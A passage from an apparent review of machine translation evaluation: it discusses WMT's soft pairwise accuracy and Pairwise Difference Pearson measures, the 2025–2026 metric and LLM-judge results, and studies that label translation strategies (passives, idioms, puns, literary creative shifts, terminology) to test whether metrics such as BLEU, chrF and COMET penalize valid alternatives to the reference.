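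Their replacement, *soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA), has been WMT's system-level measure since 2024. For systems *i* and *j*, a program repeatedly shuffles which system produced which of the two translations of each segment. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which *i*'s lead over *j* is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that *i* is clearly better, a value near 1 that it is clearly worse, and 0.5 that the two can't be told apart. The program computes one p-value from the human ratings (h) and one from the metric (m), and for N systems

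$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|\,p^{h}_{ij} - p^{m}_{ij}\,\right|\right)$$

For X and Y on a thousand segments, the human p-value would be close to 1 and the metric's close to 0, so the pair would add almost nothing to the sum. A metric that showed no difference between the two systems would get half a point. SPA penalizes a confident mistake more than indecision.

WMT has used two segment-level measures that look similar but behave quite differently. The one used in 2024 and 2025 is a form of pairwise accuracy. For each pair of translations of the same source, the judges either prefer one or rate them equal, and the metric gets a point if its scores agree. Learned metrics almost never give two translations identical scores, so the procedure treats small score differences as ties.

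The 2026 measure is *Pairwise Difference Pearson* (PDP), which Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, proposed. It also compares only translations of the same source, but it takes the size of the differences into account. With Δm and Δh now standing for the differences between two translations of one segment, and the sums running over all such pairs in the test set, it is

$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum \Delta m\,\Delta h}{\sqrt{\sum (\Delta m)^2 \ \sum (\Delta h)^2}}$$

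PDP is 1 when the metric's differences are exactly proportional to the human ones and 0 when they are unrelated. It suits valid alternatives better than accuracy does because it reflects the size of the metric's errors. If judges rate two translations 96 and 95, accuracy is the same whether the metric gives them 43 and 92 or 91 and 92, since both pairs are in the wrong order. PDP is much lower for the 49-point gap than for the 1-point gap.

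Dilanni and Deutsch calculated both measures on WMT's 2024 English–German data. The numbers in brackets are ranks among 26 metrics.

| Metric | Accuracy with ties | PDP |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | 0.530 (3) | 0.443 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.482 (11) | 0.322 (7) |
| chrF | 0.431 (22) | 0.192 (21) |
| BLEU | 0.431 (23) | 0.151 (23) |
| Candidate only (sentinel) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| Same score for every translation of a segment | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |

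A metric that can't distinguish between translations of the same source gets an accuracy of 0.429 (last row), because the judges often rated two translations equal. chrF and BLEU score barely above that. The candidate-only sentinel can't check whether the meaning is right, but it still came sixth on accuracy. Dilanni and Deutsch found that accuracy depends more on how many errors a metric detects, and PDP more on how serious they are, so a metric that detects many small style errors does well on accuracy.

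They also treated extra rounds of human annotation as if they were metrics. On WMT's 2023 English–German data, these rounds ranked first and second on PDP but only fifth and eighth on accuracy, behind several automatic metrics. PDP's main weakness is that one extreme score can distort it.

### WMT's results for 2025

In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic evaluators with human ratings. For most language pairs, the annotators used *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), marking the errors in a passage and then rating it from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. GPT-4.1 served as an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to rate translations, and was given no reference.

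| Evaluator | Segment level (accuracy) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| Candidate only (sentinel) | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.489 | 0.849 |

GPT-4.1 was the best evaluator at system level but did worse than the candidate-only sentinel at segment level. chrF outperformed COMET-22 at both levels. This seems to count against the idea that string matching misjudges good translations.

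Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level result surprising and say it needs more analysis. They list several possible causes. The source texts were deliberately difficult, and the segments were as long as paragraphs, so each language pair had fewer of them. The test also covered more languages than before, with a wider range of translation quality. Some systems produced the wrong language, dialect or script. To check whether string-matching metrics did well at system level because of SPA, they repeated the comparison with ordinary pairwise accuracy. The results barely changed, with chrF at 0.783 and COMET-22 at 0.701.

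They also say that SPA isn't quite right for BLEU and chrF, because it averages segment scores where the official scores pool the counts.

The choice of segments may matter too. One program picked sources that looked hard to translate. Another used chrF to compare every two systems' translations of each source, and people rated only the more varied half, which saved them from rating near-identical translations. Varied wording should make scoring harder for a string metric, so chrF's good result on these segments counts in its favour. But the selection dropped the segments on which chrF could hardly have distinguished the systems. The segments may also have varied because some translations were bad, and those are easy to score low.

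### Systems that tune on the metric

Developers can use a metric while building a system as well as afterwards. In *re-ranking*, the system produces many translations of each passage and a program keeps the one with the highest metric score. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, the program compares the translations with each other and keeps the one most similar to the rest on average, often using COMET to measure similarity. Developers also use metrics as the reward in reinforcement learning.

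A system tuned to a metric can get points that an untuned system of the same quality doesn't. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that an automatic ranking may favour systems that use re-ranking, and that the human ranking will replace it.

To measure the effect, Lavie and colleagues recalculated SPA using only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned on a metric, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

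| Evaluator | All systems | Untuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Candidate only (sentinel) | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

COMET-22 rose by 0.06, while the string metrics, which few developers still tune on, did not change. So some of COMET's poor result came from the systems in the test, though it remained slightly behind chrF even without them. The sentinel gained the most, perhaps because its developers trained it on mostly the same human ratings as COMET, so tuning a system for one also raises its score on the other.

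Tuning may also affect how systems translate. If a metric gives free translations slightly lower scores, a program that selects by that metric will keep fewer of them. The system then translates less freely and scores higher when evaluated with the same metric. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

### WMT's results for 2026

The language models do better in the 2026 results. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces the official figures for eight language directions and adds its own evaluator, TransRubric.

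| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric (LLM judge) | no | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (LLM judge) | no | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (LLM judge) | no | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |

The best LLM judges lead at system level and, by a wide margin, at segment level. At system level, chrF is only 0.034 behind the best judge and is again ahead of COMET-22.

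chrF's single-segment figures of 0.554 and 0.601 don't show an improvement, because the first is an accuracy and the second a correlation. On the 2024 data, chrF got 0.431 on one measure and 0.192 on the other for the same scores. The version of PDP used in 2026 is also "screen-based", which presumably means that it pairs only translations an annotator saw together. In 2026, WMT's annotators saw three translations of a passage at once, a method called contrastive ESA. Garland and Berger (2026) note in *Pterodactyl* that this was its first use at WMT, so nobody could know in advance how the ratings would differ from earlier ones.

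SPA is the system-level measure in both years, but its figures aren't comparable between them either. Four of the eight directions, such as Czech to Vietnamese and English to Northern Sámi, were new to WMT. The references also changed from professional translations made from scratch in 2025 to corrected or automatically selected machine output in 2026, which probably helps string metrics.

The change of measure may explain some of the LLM judges' rise at segment level, but probably not much. On the 2024 data, an LLM judge called gemba_esa ranked lower on PDP (ninth) than on accuracy (seventh). The rise may also reflect newer models and possibly more consistent side-by-side ratings.

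Even people agree only moderately about single passages. Tencent's team had ten annotators, all English majors, rate three translations of each of 217 texts. English experts then revised the ratings and averaged them into a standard. On average, an annotator agreed with the standard about which of two translations was better only 54.7% of the time, even though the standard was based on the annotators' own scores. TransRubric agreed with it 59.9% of the time. So a metric that disagrees with one annotator about one passage is not necessarily wrong.

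### What a high correlation can hide

A system-level SPA of 0.89 is good evidence that chrF didn't often reverse the order of the systems in that test, but it doesn't show that valid alternatives lost few points. In the toy case with equal departure rates, the metric wrongly takes 30 points off nearly a third of the segments and still ranks X and Y correctly.

An average over many pairs can also hide an error on the pair that matters. Suppose four weak systems are added to X and Y, and the metric ranks all four correctly. It then gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, a pairwise accuracy of 93%, but still puts the two best systems in the wrong order. BLEU made this kind of error in 2019, when the system that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU score among the best seven.

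A metric's mistakes may also go undetected. In 2025, WMT's organisers used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would rate, with a slight preference for small open models. A good system that the metrics scored too low could have been dropped at that stage, and the human ranking would not have revealed the mistake. For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every system, but to show them output from weaker ones less and less often.

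Segment-level agreement is more relevant here because it compares translations of the same passage. But annotators rate how good a translation is and don't record whether it departs from the reference. A metric can reach a respectable PDP mostly by scoring bad translations low, even if it also takes points off good translations that depart from the reference. To separate these two effects, someone has to label the departures.

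Lost points are more likely to change the ranking when systems are close in quality. In the inequality above, if the difference in error rates is small, a small difference in departure rates is enough to reverse the ranking. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) includes a test on WMT's 2025 human ratings for English into Chinese and Russian. Metrics that score one translation at a time, such as COMETKiwi, a reference-free relative of COMET, picked the best of several translations about 12.5% of the time, which is close to random guessing. Reference bias can't explain this failure, because these metrics don't use a reference. The test shows that ordinary metrics can do little to separate candidates that are all fairly good, so any consistent preference for certain wording has more influence on the result.

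The problem also grows once systems match or beat the reference. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which judges ranked the human reference alone in the top group with three in which it ranked near the middle. On the latter three, SPA was 0.152 lower for chrF and 0.151 lower for BLEU, but only 0.043 lower for COMET-22. GPT-4.1 used no reference and its SPA was still 0.030 lower, so a little of the drop may come from the language pairs themselves. The rest is consistent with the better systems no longer translating like the reference translator.

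The ranking is probably least reliable when comparing a general language model with a dedicated translation model that its developers tuned on COMET, especially on fiction or advertising, where good translators rework sentences freely. The two may be close in quality but word things differently, and the tuned model has an advantage on COMET. Comparing two versions of the same system is safer, as Callison-Burch and colleagues advised, but a change in training data can also change a system's style.

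## Labelling how a passage was translated

The inequality in the previous section depends on how often each system departs from the reference without making a mistake. A score doesn't give that rate, so someone has to count these departures in the translations. In *strategy annotation*, annotators pick out elements of the source, such as passives or idioms, and label how each translation renders them, whether or not the result contains a mistake.

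### Two questions about one sentence

Error annotation, by contrast, leaves correct translations unmarked. In *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had two bilingual annotators check 650 Korean translations of English questions full of names. They found errors in 459, and in 266 the error was a mistranslated name. For example, a Korean translation should spell out the name of the film review site Rotten Tomatoes by sound, and the annotators would mark a literal translation as an error. But the 191 correct translations got no label, so the data don't show which of them spelled a name by sound and which used an established Korean one.

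For the train sentence, the two kinds of annotation give four combinations. The first candidate is also the reference for the BLEU scores.

| Candidate | Strategy | Error | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was told that the train had been cancelled | passive kept | none | 100 |
| I was told that the train had been delayed (B) | passive kept | wrong event | 86.3 |
| They told me the train was cancelled (A) | active clause | none | 12.4 |
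| They told me the train was delayed | active clause | wrong event | 11.7 |

BLEU scores follow the strategy column far more closely than the error column. An annotator who recorded only errors would see that A's score is wrong, but not what A has in common with the last candidate.

### Whose labels

Long before BLEU, Jean-Paul Vinay and Jean Darbelnet set out seven translation procedures in their 1958 comparison of French and English style. Three stay close to the source: borrowing a word, translating an expression part by part (*calque*), and translating literally. *Transposition* changes the word class, as when a verb in the source becomes the noun in "the train's cancellation". *Modulation* changes the point of view, as when "they told me" translates a passive. *Equivalence* uses a different expression for the same situation, and *adaptation* replaces something the target culture lacks.

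Andrew Chesterman's *Memes of Translation* (1997) lists thirty strategies, ten each for syntax, meaning and pragmatics. Molina and Hurtado Albir list eighteen techniques. The categories in these lists don't match. Expanding "Golden Gate" to "Golden Gate Bridge" is an *explicitness change* for Chesterman and an *amplification* for Molina and Hurtado Albir, and it fits none of Vinay and Darbelnet's seven procedures. Counts made with different lists are therefore not comparable.

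Bonnie Dorr's *Machine Translation Divergences* (1994) defines seven classes of differences in how two languages express the same content, so that a program can handle them. English uses an adjective in "I am hungry" where German uses a noun in "Ich habe Hunger" ("I have hunger"). A translator has little choice there, but can choose freely between "I was told" and "they told me". An annotator who wants to count translators' choices has to exclude changes that the languages force.

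Computational studies mostly use short lists of labels made for one phenomenon. *It's Not a Walk in the Park!* (2025), a study of idioms in speech translation, has separate labels for correct translations that use an idiom, correct translations that paraphrase it, and literal translations. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) sorts translations of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* by whether they adapt the text to the reader's culture (*domestication*) or keep it foreign (*foreignization*). Every model used one of these two strategies in over 80% of cases, mostly domestication, and reasoning models domesticated more than the others. A metric that penalizes domestication would therefore penalize reasoning models more often.

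### From labels to a comparison

The studies below follow roughly the same procedure, though none carries out every step equally well:

1. Choose the source elements before looking at the translations. Otherwise annotators notice the elements that somebody translated in an unusual way and miss the rest.
2. Define the labels, with a rule for borderline cases.
3. Label the human and the machine translations, including the reference. A mismatch with the reference can come from either side.
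4. Have at least two people label some of the same elements and measure how well they agree.
5. Compare how often each label occurs in each system's output and in the human translation.
6. Set these counts beside the scores from BLEU, chrF++ and COMET.

Agreement is harder to measure than it looks, because one label is usually much more common than the others. Suppose two annotators sort 100 translated idioms into "literal" and "not literal". Both choose "literal" for 90 of them, and they disagree on the other 10, five each way. They agree 90% of the time, but two people who nearly always answer "literal" would agree often by chance. The usual correction is

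$$\text{agreement} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa takes P_e from how often each annotator uses each label, which here gives 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and a kappa of −0.05. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance differently, as 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and comes out at 0.89. So the same labels look worthless on one measure and excellent on the other. Neither figure reveals that the two annotators never agreed on a single non-literal translation, which is the label the study would be about. Agreement on the rare label deserves its own figure.

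The next table uses **invented figures** to show why the counts are useful. Two systems each translate 100 German passives, and the reference keeps all of them passive. As in the earlier toy case, the metric deducts 30 points for a valid departure and 15 for an error.

| Invented example | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Passive kept, no error | 60 | 76 |
| Active clause, no error | 4 | 20 |
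| Passive kept, with an error | 36 | 4 |
| Average points lost | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Systems P and Q have the same score. The strategy labels show that Q turns passives into active clauses five times as often as P, and the error labels show that P makes nine times as many mistakes as Q. Both sets of labels are needed to see that most of P's lost points come from errors, while about nine tenths of Q's come from correct translations.

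### Passives between Chinese and English

Whether a clause is passive is about as factual as a strategy label can be. For *Bidirectional Chinese and English Passive Sentences Dataset for Machine Translation*, Ma, Pastells and colleagues (2026) took 73,965 sentence pairs from five collections of human translations. They chose the passive because it is about eight times as common in English as in Chinese, and Chinese speakers mostly reserve it for unwelcome events. A translator working into Chinese therefore often needs another structure, such as making the affected thing the topic of the sentence or using the *ba* construction, which moves the object in front of the verb.

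Ma and colleagues wrote rules that assign labels based on the output of grammar-analysis software. The rules for Chinese cover eight strategies, two of which count as passive. The rules for English distinguish passives formed with *be*, *get*, *have* and *become* from active sentences. The researchers then compared two open translation systems with the human translators. The table gives the share of passives that stayed passive.

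| Source construction | Human translators | OPUS-MT | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| English *be* passive into Chinese | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| Chinese *bei* passive into English | 44% | 75% | 74% |

Both systems follow the source construction much more often than people do. The labelling rules make some mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

For this construction and language pair, the human translations are the freer ones, so a candidate that sensibly keeps the passive will often be compared with an active sentence in the reference and lose points for being literal. The earlier evidence suggests that references usually stay close to the source, in which case freer translations can lose points instead.

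For a closer comparison, Ma and colleagues corrected the labels for 450 sentences by hand and ran six systems on those sentences. The table shows the results for the 250 English passives translated into Chinese. The last column counts the different constructions each system used, while the human translations used 18.

| System | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET | Constructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 29.7 | 28.7 | 85.2 | 16 |
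| DeepL Classic | 28.7 | 28.1 | 84.2 | 13 |
| DeepL Next-gen | 23.7 | 23.7 | 84.6 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 84.0 | 16 |
| OPUS-MT | 21.0 | 21.4 | 78.1 | 17 |
| NLLB | 17.8 | 18.2 | 74.1 | 10 |

The two DeepL systems are the most informative comparison. The newer one uses 19 constructions, compared with 13 for the older one, and scores five points lower on BLEU but slightly higher on COMET. We would expect this if string matching penalized varied constructions. But Google Translate and GPT-5 both use 16 constructions and are nearly seven BLEU points apart, so something else, possibly just vocabulary, must explain that gap.

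Ma and colleagues conclude that the language models were better at using varied constructions. The counts support this only for translation into Chinese. Into English, GPT-5 and DeepL Classic each used all five labelled constructions, and Google Translate and DeepL Next-gen each used four. A count of distinct constructions is also unreliable, since one odd sentence can raise it by one. Nobody rated the quality of the translations, so the table can't show whether the lower BLEU scores were undeserved.

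Ma and colleagues also measured how often each system chose the same voice and construction as the human translator. This measures agreement with one person's choice rather than accuracy, so it has the same problem as scoring wording against a single reference. In one of their examples, a Chinese sentence asks whether would-be imperialists hadn't ended up beaten. The human translator wrote "get struck down themselves" and GPT-5 wrote "ended up being overthrown". Ma and colleagues prefer the *get* passive because it conveys more force, but GPT-5's version would still be acceptable in most settings.

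*Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* (2025) also examines the Chinese *bei* passive. Researchers trained three translation systems further to use it for unwelcome events and avoid it for neutral or welcome ones. All three got better at using it appropriately, but their BLEU, chrF and COMETKiwi scores fell slightly on two general test sets. The average scores therefore showed no gain from a change that a Chinese reader might well notice, probably in part because few sentences in a general test set contain such a passive.

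### Idioms and puns

Translation strategy and quality are hard to separate for idioms, because translating an idiom literally is usually a mistake. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) includes a saying that means "a drop in the ocean". One model translated it word for word as "Cumin in a camel's mouth", and an annotator rated the translation 1 out of 5 for accuracy. COMET's scores for Gemini 3's translations had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human ratings, compared with 0.166 for BLEU's.

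This is good evidence for learned metrics, and it agrees with COMET-22's strong result on idioms in the test suite by Avramidis and colleagues. It shows that COMET can distinguish a failed literal translation from a successful idiomatic one, but not that COMET gives equal scores to an English idiom and a plain paraphrase such as "far too little". The labels in *It's Not a Walk in the Park!* would make it possible to test this, because they separate idioms from paraphrases.

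*Proverbs Run in Pairs* (2025) looks more directly for unfair gaps, using pairs of translations that were about equally similar to the reference, measured by comparing sentence vectors, but that differed by more than 5 points on BLEU or 10 on chrF++ and COMET. In the pairs that researchers checked by hand, BLEU and chrF++ were sensitive to surface wording, and even COMET handled metaphor and heavy rephrasing poorly. The method depends on the sentence vectors, which may miss a real difference in meaning between two translations.

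Puns allow a cleaner test because a literal translation can be fluent and accurate and still lose the joke. In *Puns Lost in Translation*, annotators labelled French translations of English puns for whether they preserved the meaning and whether they contained wordplay. A translation counted as successful if it did both. These labels don't record how each pun was translated, but the sets of translations differ in approach. One consists of literal machine translations from 2023, and another comes from DSGT, a system built for puns, whose translations were often not literal.

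| Translations | Judged successful | BLEU | chrF++ | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 100% | 40.4 | 57.1 | 76.9 |
| DSGT | 77% | 27.7 | 48.5 | 75.7 |
| Literal machine translations | 36% | 38.0 | 54.6 | 76.5 |

People judged DSGT's translations successful about twice as often as the literal ones, yet DSGT scored ten points lower on BLEU and six points lower on chrF++. The three sets had nearly the same xCOMET scores. Most puns had several references, all with wordplay, but this did not solve the problem.

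The ten French references for "Old photographers never die, they just lose their focus" show why. Most open with some version of "old photographers don't die" and end with different jokes about lenses, film, blur or tripods. A literal translation matches the shared opening and misses only the last few words, while a new joke that rebuilds the sentence misses much more.

Annotators had also marked the words that carry each pun in the references, so the researchers could count how many candidates contain one of those words. This measure ranks the three sets correctly, with 60% for the professionals, 51% for DSGT and 44% for the literal translations. Over the twelve sets of translations, its rank correlation with human judgement is 0.95, compared with 0.56 for BLEU and 0.71 for chrF++. Nine of the twelve sets mix the professional and literal translations in different proportions, which makes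 a high correlation easier to reach. But on nine real entries from 2025, the figures were 0.95 and 0.38.

The measure can also miss valid translations. For a joke about the flower business, one candidate used "en pleine floraison" ("in full bloom"). The pun worked, but the measure counted it as a failure because the references' puns used other words for blossoming. A list of acceptable words also leaves out valid options, though fewer than a list of references does.

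### Creative shifts in literary translation

Literary translators are likely to produce valid alternatives more often than other translators, because they translate style as well as meaning. In *Creativity Bias*, Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026) labelled such choices in detail and compared the labels with the output of nine metrics and an LLM judge.

The study used a poem, a short story and a thriller in English, and another of each in Russian. The six texts are 97 to 182 words long. The English texts were translated into Dutch and Catalan, and the Russian ones into Dutch. Each text has three versions in each target language: one by a professional literary translator working alone, one by GPT-4o, and one by a professional literary translator correcting GPT-4o's output. This makes 27 translations. GPT-4o's prompt asked for a creative translation and described the author and the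 scene.

Two doctoral students marked the *units of creative potential* in each source, meaning places that a translator can't handle by routine, such as metaphors, idioms and comparisons. Three doctoral students who had worked as translators then labelled how each version translated them. A *creative shift* deviates from the original, and a *reproduction* carries it over or uses an established translation. For example, in the English short story, a character "had emerged" from her book. The Catalan human translator wrote that she had lifted her head, which is a creative shift. GPT-4o wrote that she "had come out", which is a reproduction. Across all versions, the students labelled 564 units, of which 204 were creative shifts, 352 were reproductions and 8 were omissions.

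A shift can also be a blunder, so the professional translators marked errors and their severity, and gave *kudos* to solutions they found especially good. One number, the *creativity index*, combines all this:

$$CI = \left(\frac{\text{creative shifts}}{\text{units}} - \frac{\text{error points} - \text{kudos}}{\text{words in source}}\right) \times 100$$

For example, the English thriller has 154 words, and the published figures imply 20 units. The Dutch human translation has 12 creative shifts, 6 error points and one kudos, so its index is (12/20 − 5/154) × 100 = 56.8. GPT-4o's version has 5 shifts, 29 error points and one kudos, so its index is 6.8. One creative shift adds 5 points to the index here and one error point subtracts 0.65, so a single shift outweighs seven error points. That ratio depends on how many units the annotators found per word. The index is a convenient summary, but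 the separate counts are easier to interpret.

The human version, which had the most creative shifts, served as the reference. Seven of the nine metrics need a reference, so they scored only the corrected and machine versions. The table gives averages for those two versions.

| Language pair and version | Creativity index | BLEU | chrF2 | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Dutch, corrected | 28.9 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 82.4 |
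| English–Dutch, GPT-4o | −15.9 | 31.4 | 54.2 | 80.0 |
| English–Catalan, corrected | 15.2 | 16.0 | 36.9 | 67.6 |
| English–Catalan, GPT-4o | −31.6 | 14.6 | 35.0 | 68.8 |
| Russian–Dutch, corrected | 32.2 | 20.3 | 42.4 | 72.7 |
| Russian–Dutch, GPT-4o | −50.8 | 14.5 | 40.0 | 73.3 |

BLEU and chrF2, the usual form of chrF, rank the corrected version higher in all three language pairs. COMET does so only for English–Dutch, although the professionals saw a large difference in each one. Most of that difference comes from errors, so creativity alone does not explain it.

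Across all texts, BLEU and chrF2 had the highest rank correlation with the number of creative shifts, at only 0.2. Four metrics had negative correlations, the lowest at −0.31. Agreement with the error marks was better but still weak, with BLEURT highest at 0.39.

A rank correlation has to exceed about 0.47 with 18 translations, or about 0.38 with 27, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. None of the correlations with creative shifts comes near these thresholds, so they are consistent with a metric that ignores creative shifts as well as one that mildly penalizes them. Pooling three language pairs adds noise, because every metric gives English–Dutch higher scores than the other two pairs. The correlations with creative shifts were much higher for thrillers than for poems, which is plausible because thrillers contain fewer shifts, but each genre has only two source texts.

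The evidence on the LLM judge is stronger because it is based on hundreds of individual marks. GPT-5.2 looked for errors sentence by sentence. Separately, it received the list of units and labelled each as a creative shift, a reproduction or an omission. The totals below are sums of the counts for each text.

| Marks | Human version | Corrected version | GPT-4o version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, professionals | 49 | 80 | 157 |
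| Errors, GPT-5.2 | 104 | 110 | 109 |
| Creative shifts, annotators | 103 | 68 | 33 |
| Creative shifts, GPT-5.2 | 55 | 56 | 54 |

The human annotations showed large differences between the three kinds of translation, while GPT-5.2's annotations were nearly alike for all three. Compared with the professionals, GPT-5.2 was significantly more likely to mark errors in the human versions and less likely to do so in GPT-4o's. Only 28% of its error marks overlapped with a professional's. Its labels for the units matched the annotators' in 63.6% of cases, but labelling every unit "reproduction" would have matched 62.4%.

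The professionals gave kudos 38 times, and GPT-5.2 marked 15 of those solutions as errors, seven of them major. In the English short story a character is "inwardly assenting", and the Dutch translator wrote that she tacitly had to agree. The professionals praised this solution, but GPT-5.2 marked it down.

In one of the cultural examples, GPT-4o translated an American "second floor" literally into Dutch, which put the character a floor too high. The American second floor is one flight up, which in Dutch is the *eerste verdieping*, or "first floor". The human and corrected versions both used this correct adaptation, but GPT-5.2 marked it as an error only in the human version.

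The examples with measurements are less convincing. For "thirteen feet and two inches", the Catalan human translator wrote four metres and ten centimetres, and Gerrits and colleagues list the GPT-5.2 judge's objection as a failure to accept metric units. But the distance is 4.01 metres, so the translation is off by nine centimetres. Readers of a short story won't mind, but the objection may have been justified.

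Gerrits and colleagues stress that the study is small. Only two to four people annotated each language pair, so it is hard to separate shared judgements from personal ones. The translators also marked errors in each other's work and may have been lenient if they recognized a colleague's version. Neither point easily explains why GPT-5.2 gave all three versions nearly the same number of marks.

### When one term has several good translations

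*Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (Dahan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that human translators don't use a single translation for every technical term. For example, the concept of machine translation also appears as "MT", "translation" or "automatic translation", and writers alternate between these forms to avoid repetition or save space.

Dahan and colleagues studied English–French translations of 32 research papers and 10 conference talks on language processing. They used a glossary of 1,642 concepts to find terms in both languages, and labelled each occurrence by how it differs from the preferred term: an acronym, a shortened form, an expanded form, a near-synonym, a change of grammar, or a combination. Human translators replaced a preferred English term with a French near-synonym in about 16% of cases in the papers and 25% in the talks. In one sentence, "reported speech"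 appears in French first as *parole rapportée* and then as *discours rapporté*, both of which are valid.

Some terminology metrics count how often a translation contains the glossary's term. Others measure consistency, for example as the share of consecutive pairs of a term's occurrences that have identical translations. Suppose "reported speech" appears four times in a paper, and the translator writes *discours rapporté* the second time and *parole rapportée* the other three. Only one of the three consecutive pairs matches, so the term scores 33%. A translator who used the same wrong French term all four times would score 100%.

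In the research papers, the human translation scored 85.7 on this measure, and the four language models that Dahan and colleagues tested scored from 85.8 to 87.7. In the talks, the human translation scored 94.0 and no model scored above 84.2. Dahan and colleagues state in their abstract that machines vary their terms less than people do, but their figures support this only for the research papers. In the talks, the models varied their French terms more than the human translators did.

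When Dahan and colleagues also put the glossary's translations into the prompts, the models used the expected terms more often. In the research papers, the rate rose from 78–80% to 85–89%. They measured legitimate variation with a metric they devised, *cross-term variation*, which checks whether an alternation in the English, such as between a full term and its acronym, has a counterpart in the French. In the papers, this score fell for all four models, from 72–74 to 67–69. On the talks, their table shows a rise for two of the four, one by more than twelve points, although they report a fall for every system.

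They did not test COMET or similar metrics, which they expect to be more tolerant of synonyms. The result matters most for the counting metrics. It extends to BLEU and chrF++ only by analogy, in that both would give a lower score to *discours rapporté* wherever the reference has *parole rapportée*.

None of these counts can tell a good variant from a bad one. *TERMJUDGE* (2026) describes a metric that tries to. It passes every departure from the expected term to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with two questions. Is this an error? If not, does the document give a reason for the variation, such as a first mention or the wish to avoid repetition? Applied to the translations that Dahan and colleagues had produced, it gives these percentages of all term occurrences:

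| Verdict | Papers, plain prompt | Papers, with glossary | Talks, plain prompt | Talks, with glossary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected term | 72.2 | 78.5 | 67.5 | 79.2 |
| Justified variation | 11.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Unjustified variation | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Wrong term | 11.7 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 9.3 |
| Other errors | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The glossary looks like a clear improvement in the talks because it mostly removed errors there. Wrong terms account for 9.3 of the 11.7 points gained. In the papers, justified variation accounts for 2.4 of the 6.3 points gained, more than a third. Both accounts are therefore partly right, and how far each one holds depends on the kind of text.

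### Are the labels too subjective to use?

Labels can be less repeatable than metric scores because they involve judgment, though the amount of judgment varies considerably. Two master's students in translation agreed closely when they independently labelled 598 French translations of 93 puns, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.90 for wordplay and 0.84 for meaning. However, most of the translations were literal, and a common label can inflate AC1, as the example with 100 idioms shows. For types of term variation, one linguist's labels matched the automatic ones in 84% of 50 sampled pairs.

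Labels are less reliable when they include a judgement of the translator's choice. In a separate test of *TERMJUDGE* on geoscience articles, the language model's labels matched those of human annotators fairly well on whether a term contained an error. But the model labelled a variation unjustified 149 times, and in 104 of those cases the annotators had marked nothing. Of the 101 cases they had marked purely as inconsistent, it labelled four unjustified. The labels differed partly because the annotators recorded variation without judging whether it had a reason. This supports labelling what the translator did before judging it.

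Human quality ratings are hardly more objective than labels for how a passage was translated, since Tencent's annotators often disagreed with their own panel's average. But nobody proposes giving them up for that reason.

Strategy labels don't measure quality. OPUS-MT used 17 different constructions for the English passives and was still the second-worst system on every metric. GPT-4o's Dutch version of the Russian poem has seven creative shifts and 176 error points. Counting shifts alone would make it look more inventive than the human Catalan translation of the English thriller, which has three shifts and four error points and is clearly the better translation.

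But the labels were never meant to replace a quality judgement. Their use is to hold quality constant while the wording changes. Suppose annotators have labelled both the strategy and the errors in a set of translations, and the strategy in the reference as well. Take only the translations without errors and split them by whether they handle the element as the reference does. The difference between the average scores of the two groups is an estimate of *d*, the deduction for a valid departure:

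$$d = \bar S(\text{no error, same strategy}) - \bar S(\text{no error, different strategy})$$

For the train sentence, "I was informed that the train had been cancelled" is correct and passive like the reference, and scores 66.1 on BLEU. Candidate A is correct but active, and scores 12.4. The difference, *d*, is about 54 points, which is far too high for an average because A changes more than the voice. A few hundred labelled passages would give a steadier estimate. The translations compared must come from the same source passage, because translators tend to rephrase difficult passages, which score lower anyway.

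Ma and colleagues, Gerrits and colleagues and the pun researchers all report their labels alongside scores for whole texts or whole systems, which mix *d* with every other difference between those texts or systems. Breaking the scores down by passage would need no new references. The 450 passives already have translations and strategy labels, so only the errors still need to be marked.

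## The same problem in other text-generation tasks

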